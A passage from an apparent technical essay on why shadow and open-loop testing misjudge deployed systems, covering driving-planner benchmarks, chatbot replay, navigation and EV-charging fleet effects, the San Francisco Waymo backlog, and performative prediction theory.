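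According to Wang and colleagues, *Scaling laws of motion forecasting and planning*, a 2025 Waymo technical report by Baniodeh, Goel and others, found that within one family of models, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures follow a regular curve as the models get more data and computing power. The relationship does not hold between families with different designs. This suggests that a company can learn a good deal from open-loop loss when it enlarges a planner it already understands, but much less when it replaces that planner with a new design.

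### What closed-loop simulators leave out

A closed-loop score depends on how the simulator moves the other vehicles. When they follow recorded tracks, a car that cuts in sharply can look safe because the driver behind neither brakes nor swerves. Wang and colleagues expect such tests to penalize aggressive driving too little and reward defensive driving too much.

nuPlan also offers vehicles that react. They follow their lanes and set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based mainly on the distance to the vehicle ahead and its relative speed. The formula has no term for whether a driver would accept a gap, so it cannot show whether the van would have moved over. *Towards learning-based planning* points out a further problem with its own results. The rule-based planner that won in closed loop uses the same formula as the simulated traffic, which may have given it an unfair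 advantage. Part of the gap between rule-based and learned planners could therefore come from the simulator.

Simulators that replay recorded traffic, such as nuPlan, also generally do not produce camera images for the new positions a car reaches. CARLA generates images with computer graphics, but according to the NAVSIM paper, they differ enough from real ones to make results hard to transfer. A planner might fail in CARLA because it misreads the graphics, or succeed there and then fail on a real wet road at dusk. No test of a single car, however realistic, shows how overall traffic changes when many cars run the same planner.

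Faults in the test software can also break the feedback loop between a planner's actions and its next inputs. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes several in Bench2Drive. Many planners output a path, which a separate program, the controller, turns into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle towards the planner's path and another towards a point on the route the car is supposed to follow. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller, or when the car is far off its intended line. In some scenarios, the route angle replaced the planner's steering in more than half of all frames.

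So the controller, like the human driver in shadow mode, was bringing the car back before the planner's errors could build up. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off and tested two well-known planners on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it completed no routes successfully, down from three. VAD's score hardly changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. They also tested a dummy planner that ignored its cameras, drove at a constant five metres per second and steered towards the route point. It scored 48.57, within five points of both planners under the original rules.

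The test also placed the route point too far ahead of the car. In the training data, the point was typically about five metres ahead. In the test, it was typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 metres ahead for VAD, so both planners received directions that were rare or absent in their training data. Moving the point closer raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. After both corrections, UniAD's score was about half its original value and VAD's was seven points above its original value.

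Ten routes is a small sample, and only two of the eight planners that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined use the default controller. The faults do not overturn the comparison with NAVSIM. UniAD was already last, and its corrected score over all 220 routes is 37.58, so its rank would stay the same. However, the study did not examine six of the eight planners in that comparison, so these results do not show whether their scores would change.

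Bench2Drive's comfort score had a simpler defect in that it rewarded standing still. It divided each drive into one-second pieces and measured the share that were smooth. A stationary car counted as smooth, so a planner stuck at a junction kept adding comfortable seconds. Errors in the calculation also made most real driving count as uncomfortable. Across the eight planners, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and measured comfort by distance travelled, the correlation fell to 0.06.

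Most of these faults benefited planners that were driving badly, and the researchers found them by rerunning the planners and recording every frame. A closed-loop result is better evidence than a replay only if the system under test was in control, and a published score does not show whether it was.

### Replaying a conversation

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they test a new assistant on logged conversations. Suppose a customer writes that she needs to change her hotel booking. The old assistant asks which date she would like, and she replies, "The 14th." The new assistant would have asked whether she wanted to change the date or the room, but the logged reply answers the old assistant's question.

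The tester can continue the replay in two ways, and neither works well. The first is to leave the old assistant's question in the transcript and ask the candidate for the next reply. This is like returning the car to the human driver's position after every frame, because the candidate always continues a conversation that another assistant conducted and never has to deal with the results of its own earlier replies. The second is to insert the candidate's question and keep the customer's logged answer. The candidate then has to make sense of "The 14th" as an answer to a question about dates or rooms. It can do that here, but after a few more turns the candidate's replies and the customer's logged answers may no longer be about the same thing.

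The first reply is an exception, because the customer wrote her opening message before any assistant had answered. Replay can therefore test the candidate's response to that message fairly, at least until customers learn what the new assistant is like and start writing to it differently.

Small error rates can compound here too. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. Its error rate is e when it starts each prediction from the correct previous item, as in a replay. When it has to start from its own previous prediction, the expected number of mistakes over T items is

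T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e)

Replay underestimates the number of mistakes in a chain of yes-or-no items where each error reverses everything that follows, until another error reverses it back. With an error rate of 1%, the replay estimate for ten items is 0.1 mistakes, but the true expected number is about 0.5. For a hundred items, the replay estimate is 1 and the true expected number is about 29.

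Unlike in this chain, the customer in a conversation can object. If the candidate starts changing the wrong booking, she may say so in her next message, and the mistake wastes one turn. She may also fail to notice until the confirmation arrives. The first case is like the planner that recovers, and the second is like the planner that doesn't. A log of the old assistant's conversations contains neither case, because the old assistant never made that mistake with her. The log also can't show how long the new conversation would last. If the candidate's question settles the matter in two turns, she would never have written the four remaining messages in the log.

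An interactive test needs somebody to play the customer. Paid testers can do it, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't have a real booking to lose. A second language model, given instructions about what the customer wants, can play the part thousands of times overnight. Its replies depend on what the candidate said, so the loop is closed, but the result depends on how closely the simulated customer resembles a real one, much as nuPlan's results depend on its traffic formula. If the simulated customer patiently answers every question, the test will favour an assistant that asks too many, while a real customer might give up and telephone the hotel.

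## When many machines act on the same prediction

A closed-loop test of one car or chatbot shows how that copy handles the results of its own decisions. A company that is satisfied with a system will install it in thousands of cars, phones or chargers. These copies run the same software on similar data, so they tend to make the same decision at the same time, and together they can change conditions that no single copy could affect. The size of this effect depends on the fleet share, the fraction of actors in an environment that follow the same system.

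In shadow mode the fleet share is zero, however many machines take part, because nobody acts on the candidate's output.

### One shortcut and 1,600 cars

Suppose 2,000 people drive from the same suburb to the same town every morning and can choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 + a/100 minutes, where a is the number of cars on it, and road B takes 15 + b/100 minutes. Out of habit, 1,800 drivers use A and 200 use B, so A takes 28 minutes and B takes 17.

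A company installs a router, a program that recommends routes, in 1,600 of the cars that use road A, and runs it in shadow mode. Each morning the router logs a recommendation to take road B, but the drivers take A as usual. The estimated saving in the shadow log is 11 minutes per trip.

This is almost exactly right for a single car. One extra car adds 0.01 minutes to the time on B, so its driver would save 10.99 minutes. But when the company turns the recommendations on and all 1,600 drivers follow them, B carries 1,800 cars and takes 33 minutes, so everyone who switched spends five minutes longer on the road than before.

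| Cars that switch | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Minutes saved by each driver who switches | Average for all 2,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 17 | – | 26.9 |
| 1 | 27.99 | 17.01 | 10.99 | 26.9 |
| 200 | 26 | 19 | 9 | 24.6 |
| 550 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 22.5 |
| 675 | 21.25 | 23.75 | 4.25 | 22.3 |
| 1,100 | 17 | 28 | 0 | 24.2 |
| 1,600 | 12 | 33 | −5 | 30.9 |

Each additional car that switches reduces the saving by 0.01 minutes, and the saving disappears at 1,100 cars. But once more than 550 cars have switched, A is the faster road, and a driver would do better to ignore the router. If 1,000 cars switch, a driver who follows the router still gets to work a minute sooner than she used to, so the router would look successful in a comparison with the old times even though it is sending her down the slower road.

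A trial with one car could not have revealed the problem. Suppose rain, deliveries and accidents make the travel time on B vary from morning to morning with a standard deviation of two minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6 seconds that one car adds, at the 5% significance level, researchers would need more than 600,000 mornings with the car on B and as many without it. If 200 cars switched together, they would need 16 mornings of each.

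The number of cars matters so much only because they all move the same way. If 1,600 drivers each tossed a coin to choose a road, the split would be within about 40 cars of even on most mornings, and a difference of 40 cars would change the travel time on either road by less than half a minute. Independent errors mostly cancel, but errors from a shared router add up because every driver gets the same one.

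The theory's distribution map, D(θ), takes only the model as input, but on these two roads the same router produces different travel times at every fleet share. If engineers measured a nine-minute saving with 200 cars, the result would be correct for that fleet size but would not reliably predict the saving with 1,600.

### Switching the fleet and splitting it

The engineers might respond by refitting the router every night to that day's travel times. On Tuesday the whole fleet takes B, which needs 33 minutes, while A needs only 12. On Wednesday the router sends all 1,600 cars to A, which takes 28 minutes again, while B is back to 17. On Thursday it sends them back to B, and the fleet keeps alternating. Every morning the drive takes 16 minutes longer than the router predicted. Over time the router's users average 30.5 minutes, compared with 28 before they had it. Fresher data do not help,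 because each road is fast only when the fleet is not using it.

Both roads take 22.5 minutes when 1,250 cars use A and 750 use B. At that point no driver can save time by changing roads. A router that sends its whole fleet to whichever road looks faster can never produce this split, since it can only put 200 or 1,800 cars on A. (The conditions under which Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles rule out such abrupt jumps.)

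The company can reach the equal split by dividing its fleet between the two roads each morning. The other 400 drivers are evenly divided, so the router needs to send 1,050 of its users to A and 550 to B. The cars can do this without communicating. If each one chooses A at random with a probability of about 66%, random variation will change the travel time on either road by less than half a minute on most mornings.

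The average time is lowest, at about 22.3 minutes, with 1,125 cars on A and 875 on B. A then takes 21.25 minutes and B takes 23.75. To get there from the split that makes the two times equal, the company would have to send another 125 drivers down B, which would then be 2.5 minutes slower than A. The average would fall by only about nine seconds.

Either split requires the company to know how quickly B slows as cars join it, but the shadow log shows B only with about 200 cars on it. Road engineers can often estimate that slowdown from the road's lanes and junctions. The bank in the loan example had no comparable way to estimate how borrowers would respond to its model.

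### Navigation services at different adoption rates

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, varying the share of cars that used a navigation service from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They estimated the trips from GPS records of private cars and requested a route for each trip from six services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and three versions of TomTom. At an adoption rate of 30%, a random 30% of cars followed one service's routes. The rest took the simulator's fastest route with random errors added, to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly. The researchers ran each combination ten times, changing which cars followed the service.

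As adoption rose, the number of road segments that at least one car used first increased by about 1% at most, then fell once adoption passed 25 to 50%, depending on the city and the service. When every car followed the same service, the cars used fewer segments than when none did: 12 to 14% fewer in Florence, 10 to 14% fewer in Rome and 4 to 7% fewer in Milan.

In light traffic, the services usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and more users meant larger reductions. In heavy traffic, the first users brought large reductions, but further users often added little or undid some of the benefit. In Rome, Bing Maps reduced emissions most at 20% adoption, and Google Maps at 40%. At high adoption there, emissions were 9.1% higher with Bing Maps than without any service, and 2.2% higher with Google Maps. Even TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel consumption into account, reduced emissions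 most in Rome at 70% adoption and less above that.

High adoption does not always backfire. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services reduced emissions by 19 to 22% when every car followed them. Cornacchia and colleagues link the difference between Milan and Rome to where the services send traffic, which is onto lightly used main roads in Milan and onto already busy ones in Rome. Similarly, in the two-road example, if B were wider and took 15 + b/400 minutes, it would take 19.5 minutes after all 1,600 cars had switched, and their drivers would still save 8.5 minutes each.

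A simpler simulation supports this explanation. On an artificial grid of identical streets where all cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer streets. When the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, the fastest routes interfered with each other and the reductions levelled off.

All these figures come from a simulator in which the services received no data about the jams their routes caused. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the routes reflected typical traffic, not live conditions. Cornacchia and colleagues expect continual adaptation between services and drivers to worsen the concentration, in which case their estimates are too low. The estimates could instead be too high, because a service with live data can send later drivers around a jam that earlier ones created.

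Results can look much more favourable when they cover only a service's users at one level of use. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated Salt Lake City and found that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions on average. Users whom the service moved to a different route saved 12.5% and 3.4%. The researchers, who worked for Google, used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic and expected the savings to grow as congestion returned. The Italian results suggest that whether savings grow depends on how many drivers follow the advice and how much room the recommended roads have.

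Other simulations show benefits from splitting cars between routes. Cornacchia, Nanni and Pappalardo (2023), in *One-Shot Traffic Assignment with Forward-Looking Penalization*, tested a method that gives each trip a route once and penalizes roads as it assigns them, so that later trips spread out. It reduced emissions by 18% in Milan, 28% in Florence and 46% in Rome compared with the best existing method of this kind. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another study by Cornacchia's group in which adding randomness to recommended routes reduced travel time and emissions. These methods depend on drivers accepting routes that may not be the fastest for them. Navigation companies cannot enforce that, so Cornacchia and colleagues assume that today's services optimize each request separately.

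### Electric cars and the cheapest hour

Many electricity companies charge less at night, and most electric cars let their owners schedule charging. An owner whose cheap rate begins at midnight sets the timer for midnight. One car charging at that hour causes no trouble, because the neighbours are asleep and the local transformer has spare capacity.

Charging at the cheap rate can cause problems when many neighbours do it at once. Alexeenko and Bitar (2021), in *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging*, recorded when 34 owners in New York State plugged in and how long they could wait. They then simulated every car starting at midnight, to get the cheap rate, if its owner's deadline allowed. They added the result to the demand of about 60 households, which normally peaked at 120 kilowatts. On a typical day the total stayed below 120 kilowatts, so the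 cheap rate worked as intended. But on some days the midnight peak was higher than the evening peak would have been if everyone had charged on arriving home.

An engineer could find this problem in shadow logs. If 1,000 chargers each log a planned midnight start, the engineer can add up the planned loads and see the peak before it happens. The sum is correct as long as each charger follows its timer regardless of what the others do.

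Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, used a similar sum in a randomized experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta. Few streets there had enough electric cars to strain a transformer, so the researchers put the cars into groups of ten, as if each group shared a transformer, and added their actual charging to typical household demand. They compared each group's total with capacity limits from 12 to 24 kilowatts.

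Owners of 70 of the cars received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home at night or in the middle of the day. They moved their charging as intended, and the groups then exceeded their capacity limits more than twice as often as they had in the earlier peak periods. Owners of another 70 cars received the same reward for all home charging and let software schedule it. The software made cars in the same group take turns, and the groups exceeded their limits less often in peak hours, with no matching increase at other times. The remaining 62 cars were the control group. Active users opted out of fewer than 1% of managed charging events, but 20 cars left the managed group during the experiment, compared with nine from the night-rate group. Software problems, particularly with Teslas, account for some of those departures.

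### When the price responds

Adding up planned loads works when the night rate is fixed, but it can mislead when the price follows the wholesale market, because millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour make that hour more expensive.

Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 38 simulation studies of how price-following electric cars affect local grids. In 34 of them, prices were fixed in advance. The researchers calculated the load from the cars' charging, but that load did not affect the prices. Hirth notes that control researchers call such prices open-loop. Nearly all the studies found new demand peaks, and in most of them the peak was at least double that with no electric cars or with uncontrolled charging.

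Hirth then simulated 100 German households using 2025 prices, both with and without the price responding to demand. Up to half the households had a car that charged at the cheapest times and could sell power back at expensive ones. He measured the average load in the busiest 1% of hours and adjusted it for the extra electricity the cars used.

| Price-following cars in 50 of 100 households | Change in peak, fixed prices | Change in peak, responsive prices |
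|---|---|---|
| Main case | +260% | +5% |
| Cars charge but never sell power back | +119% | −6% |
| Only half as many similar neighbourhoods in the country | +260% | +42% |
| Only a quarter as many | +260% | +78% |

With fixed prices, every car at home charged at full power in the cheapest hours. When prices responded to charging, those hours became more expensive until crowding into them no longer saved money, and charging spread out. This matches the equal-time split in the two-road example, with prices in place of travel times. Leaving out the feedback made the charging fleet look much more harmful than it would be, whereas the shadow router's log made its fleet look beneficial.

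The lower half of the table shows that a car belongs to two environments with different fleet shares. The wholesale price responds to price-following cars throughout Germany, but a transformer supplies only the cars on its own streets. If a wealthy suburb has a far higher share of price-following cars than the rest of the country, their charging barely affects the price but creates a new peak in local demand.

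The 5% figure depends on the favourable assumptions that households foresee prices perfectly within each month and that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how their customers' cars will respond. Hirth writes that anecdotal evidence suggests retailers do not yet do this. If they based each day's purchases on the previous day's demand, charging might swing between hours, just as traffic swung between roads. A transformer also has to carry the whole load, and without the adjustment for extra consumption, the peak rises by about a quarter. Hirth's paper is a preprint, and he runs a consultancy that advises companies in the electricity sector, though he says no client commissioned the work or saw it before publication.

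The earlier studies with responsive prices also found lower peaks than the fixed-price studies, but some found a weaker effect than Hirth did. Hirth reports that Lilienkamp and colleagues calculated a national peak in car charging 75% higher with fixed prices than with responsive ones. Even with responsive prices, cars in their model added as much as 40 gigawatts of demand in a single hour.

### Random start delays

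Making each charger wait for a random time can break up synchronized charging. Great Britain requires this in *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, which came into force on 30 June 2022 and cover new charge points for homes and workplaces. Before charging starts or changes power, the charge point must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, in case the maximum is raised remotely. Owners can cancel the delay. It does not apply if another system has already added an equivalent one, or while the charge point is adjusting its demand to help the grid.

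The same regulations define peak hours as 8 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 10 in the evening on weekdays, and charge points come with default settings that avoid them. Those defaults could synchronize charging, since a car plugged in at six in the evening would wait until ten along with all the others. BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements* describes the random delay as protection for the grid when many charge points are in use at once.

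A random delay of up to ten minutes prevents a sudden jump in demand, but it hardly lowers the peak. Suppose 1,000 cars are due to start charging at ten o'clock, each drawing 7 kilowatts for two hours, which is about the average charging time in Alexeenko and Bitar's pilot. Without the delay, demand jumps by 7,000 kilowatts. With the delay, it rises by about 700 kilowatts a minute, which gives the grid time to adjust, but all the cars are charging by ten past ten and the load still reaches 7,000 kilowatts. If the cars started at random times over six hours instead, only about a third would be charging at once, and the peak would be about 2,300 kilowatts.

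Spreading charging start times over a longer period, or planning them better, reduces peaks in simulations. According to Hirth's review, Jones and colleagues studied ten American distribution lines with a cheap rate that began at seven in the evening. The residential peak rose by 20% when cars started charging as soon as the cheap rate began, but fell by 5% when they started at random times.

### The San Francisco power cut

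On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis standing at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo stopped its service and resumed it a day later, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

*Autonomously navigating the real world* gives Waymo's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation from staff that a decision is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. It said they had worked in smaller outages and that it was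 now adapting them to its current scale, partly by giving all its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put Waymo's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. That is a tiny share of the region's traffic, but those cars sent all the confirmation requests in the queue for Waymo's staff.

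Such a queue can fail abruptly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. (Waymo's account does not give the real figures.) On an ordinary day, one broken traffic light produces only a few requests, which the staff answer quickly.

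Shadow units add nothing to this queue, no matter how many there are. When a car carrying one reaches a dark signal, the software logs that it would have asked for confirmation, and the human driver crosses the junction without waiting for an answer. Engineers could compare the number of logged requests with the number that the staff could handle, but the log would not show a stopped car blocking the one behind it. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the taxis in the images were blocking others, and that clearing them may mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent. He also speculates that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could have made the delays spiral.

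The power cut would have happened whatever software the cars ran, but the backlog came from the fleet's response. No source shows that Waymo missed the fault because of shadow testing, and the company's account does not describe how it tested the confirmation checks. If the checks did work in smaller outages, even real driverless operation had not exposed the problem, because too few cars had needed help at the same time.

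The Cyprus Mail article quotes Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, as arguing that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. In July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor asked California for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

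## Where repeated retraining settles

When engineers refitted the traffic router every night, its fleet kept switching between two roads. Other models stop changing after a few rounds of refitting. Such a model fits the data collected while it is deployed as well as any model of its kind could. Another model might still have a lower loss once deployed, but the current model would score better in a shadow test.

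### The update rule

In repeated retraining, a company deploys a model, collects the data that result, fits a new model to those data and deploys it in turn. If θₜ is the model in use in round t, the next one is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest DPR(θₜ, θ)

DPR(θₜ, θ) is the shadow score of θ while θₜ is the incumbent, so each round of retraining has the same result as shadow-testing every available model on the incumbent's log and deploying the one with the best score.

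In the loan example, the shadow score of θ is 1/4 − 2(μ + εθₜ)θ + θ², which is lowest at θ = μ + εθₜ. Let μ be 0.2 and ε be +0.25 again, and let the bank start with the model θ = 0.

| Round | Model | Shadow score when chosen | Deployed loss | Distance from final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 0.250 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.017 |
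| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.004 |
| Final | 0.267 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0 |

When the bank acts on the model 0.2, the repayment rates of applicants with and without a salary move to 75% and 25%. Refitting to those rates gives 0.25, and acting on that model moves the rates a little further. The changes shrink until the model reaches 0.267, which predicts rates of 76.7% and 23.3%. Acting on this model produces those same rates.

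Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it generates produces the same model. The optimal model has the lowest loss when deployed. Here that model is 0.4, and its loss is 0.170. If ε were −0.25, the models would zigzag through 0, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1625 towards a stable model of 0.16. The optimal model would then be 0.133.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a bank can check whether its model is stable by collecting data under that model, fitting the best model to those data and seeing whether the new one has a lower loss on them. Checking whether a model is optimal is harder, because the data generally contain no information about how other models would do after deployment.

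### Forecasts that come true after publication

Economists were looking for stable predictions long before machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid forecasts.

Two papers answered this argument in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. Both showed that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the effect of her own forecast and still be right.

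Suppose a mayor would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so she loses one point for every four points the published figure is above 40%. If a pollster publishes 60%, the mayor gets 55%. If he publishes 55%, she gets 56.25%. But if he publishes 56%, she loses four points and gets exactly 56%.

Simon argued graphically that such a figure exists, using a square with the published figure along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side, both from 0 to 100%. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The resulting vote cannot be below the diagonal at the left edge, because nobody gets less than 0%, or above it at the right edge, because nobody gets more than 100%. If the vote changes smoothly with the published figure, the curve between the two edges must touch or cross the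 diagonal somewhere.

A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how suppliers' price expectations affect the market, including how far the suppliers believe her, because the correct forecast depends on their degree of belief. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's (1964) model of farm prices that swing from season to season. In this model, prices could settle if the published forecasts were perfect, but they never reached equilibrium if the forecasts were even slightly wrong.

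Later work also narrowed the claim that a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Looking back, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public forecasts tend to defeat themselves.

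A forecast can also come true and do harm. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If all depositors are trackers and believe the forecaster, either a prediction of a run or a prediction that nobody will withdraw their money would come true, so the accuracy of her published forecast does not show that she chose the better one.

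The stable model does not have to be the most accurate one. In the 1954 papers, a forecast that comes true has no error, so no other forecast could be more accurate. But a lending model's predictions can match the repayment rates exactly and still have some error, because nobody knows which individual borrowers will default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the models a company can choose from may be too simple to fit the data perfectly.

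### Why the changes shrink

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under conditions involving three quantities, retraining leads to a stable model even if the company does not know how its models affect the data.

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance between two heaps is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. If a new lending model led every applicant to pay off £100 of debt, the distance would be £100. It would also be £100 if one applicant in ten paid off £1,000 and the rest did nothing. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

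distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × |θ − θ′|

In the loan example, raising θ by 0.1 changes the repayment rate in each group by 2.5 percentage points. Switching one applicant from default to repayment counts as a distance of 1, so the data move by 0.025. The sensitivity is therefore 0.025 / 0.1 = 0.25, the size of ε in the repayment formula.

The other two quantities describe the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as θ changes. The best-fitting model is at the bottom of the loss curve, where the average slope is zero. Smoothness, β, is the most the slope can change when either a case or θ moves by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, is the least the slope can rise for each unit increase in θ. A large γ means the curve has steep sides and a well-defined bottom. In the loan example, the slope changes by 2 when an outcome goes from default to repayment and by 2 for each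 unit of θ, so β and γ are both 2.

The second round of retraining starts from 0.2, the best fit on the data from the model 0, so the average slope on those data is zero at 0.2. When the bank deploys 0.2, the data move by at most 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the slope at 0.2 changes by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Since the slope rises by at least 2 per unit of θ, the new best fit is at most 0.1/2 = 0.05 away from 0.2. The next model is 0.25, which is exactly that far away.

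The same reasoning applies to any two incumbents. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from the data of θ, then

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) × |θ − θ′|

The factor εβ/γ is the feedback strength, ρ. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining leads to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. In the loan example, ρ is 0.25, and each distance in the table is a quarter of the one above it.

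If ρ is 0.25, four rounds are enough to remove 99% of the original distance, but if ρ is 0.9, that reduction is guaranteed only after 44 rounds. If borrowers take a year to respond to each new model, 44 rounds take 44 years, and it is unrealistic to assume that nothing else changes the data in that time.

Real companies also retrain on samples, which adds random error. For this case, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the models get close to the stable one and stay there, but their proof requires ρ to be below one half and a very large number of records. With ten features and one outcome, halving the final distance would take about 2,000 times as many records in every round. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows how sampling errors from earlier rounds carry over into later ones, which lets a company put a confidence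 interval around its retrained model. But retraining leads to the stable model, so a bank could have a narrow interval around 0.267 and still be far from the optimal 0.4.

### What happens without the assumptions

Perdomo and colleagues show that each assumption matters by constructing an example in which retraining fails without it.

Suppose first that the loss is not strongly convex. Let it be yθ, where the model θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and let deploying θ set the outcome y to 0.01θ, so the feedback is very weak. Retraining treats y as fixed, so the loss is a straight line in θ, and its lowest point is at one end unless y is 0. If the first model is 0.1, y is 0.001, the line slopes slightly upwards, and retraining gives −1. Then y becomes −0.01, the line slopes downwards, and retraining gives +1. The model keeps jumping between the two ends forever, and weaker feedback would not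 stop this. The stable model is 0, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

Engineers can make retraining settle in this example through regularization, here by adding a penalty that makes the loss curve upwards. With a penalty of 0.05θ², each retrained model is −0.1 times the previous one, so the models go from 1 to −0.1 to 0.01 and settle at 0. The penalty also changes which model fits best, but Perdomo and colleagues show that a suitable penalty increases deployed loss only slightly when the feedback is weak.

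Smoothness rules out losses whose slope changes abruptly. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the main part of the loss falls in a straight line until yθ reaches −1 and is then flat. A second, much smaller part makes the loss strongly convex and favours models near 1. The best model is therefore at the kink, where θ = −1/y. If y is 0.1θ and the first model is 2, then y is 0.2 and the kink is at −5. Deploying −5 makes y −0.5, which puts the kink at 2, the value of the first model. Weaker feedback makes the swings larger. If y is 0.01θ, the model alternates between 2 and −50.

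The data must also respond gradually. Suppose the outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (y − θ)². A company that deploys θ = 0 sees an outcome of 1 and retrains to θ = 1, then sees an outcome of 0 and retrains to θ = 0. Like the router, the model alternates forever. No stable model exists, although θ = ½ is optimal. Finally, if ρ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle even when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond gradually.

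### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining by simulating a lender with 18,357 real credit records, about 45% of which ended in default. Applicants could change three of the ten features in each record: how much of their available credit they were using, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. The other features, such as age, were fixed.

The lender used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a chance of default. Applicants wanted a low sum, but changing a feature carried a penalty that grew with the square of the change. An applicant's best choice was to move each changeable feature from x to x − εθ, where θ is the lender's weight on that feature. If the weight on open credit lines was 0.5 and ε was 1, an applicant reduced her number of lines by half a standard deviation.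 These changes made applicants look safer without affecting whether they would default.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small, but the models diverged when it was too large. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the experiment with two features, both of which applicants could change. There, the model settled close to the optimal one when ε was small and kept oscillating when ε was large.

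The convergence theorem covers only one of the ε values the researchers tried, 0.01. They had added a penalty to the loss that made γ about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem required ε to be below about 0.027. At ε = 0.01, a weight of 1 leads an applicant to change a feature by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

Retraining can still settle when the condition does not hold. Perdomo and colleagues tested a slower procedure, in which the lender moves its model one step towards the best fit each round instead of all the way. They had proved that this procedure settles under a stricter condition. None of the values of ε they tried met that condition, yet the procedure still settled when ε was small. A company that finds ρ above the limit therefore has no guarantee that retraining will settle, but it may.

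The simulation is weaker evidence about real lending. The credit records were real, but the researchers chose the formula for how applicants respond. It assumes that every applicant knows the lender's weights and changes her record by the same amount, so under the model in use everyone looks safer by the same margin and their ranking by risk does not change. Real applicants would differ in what they knew and what they could change.

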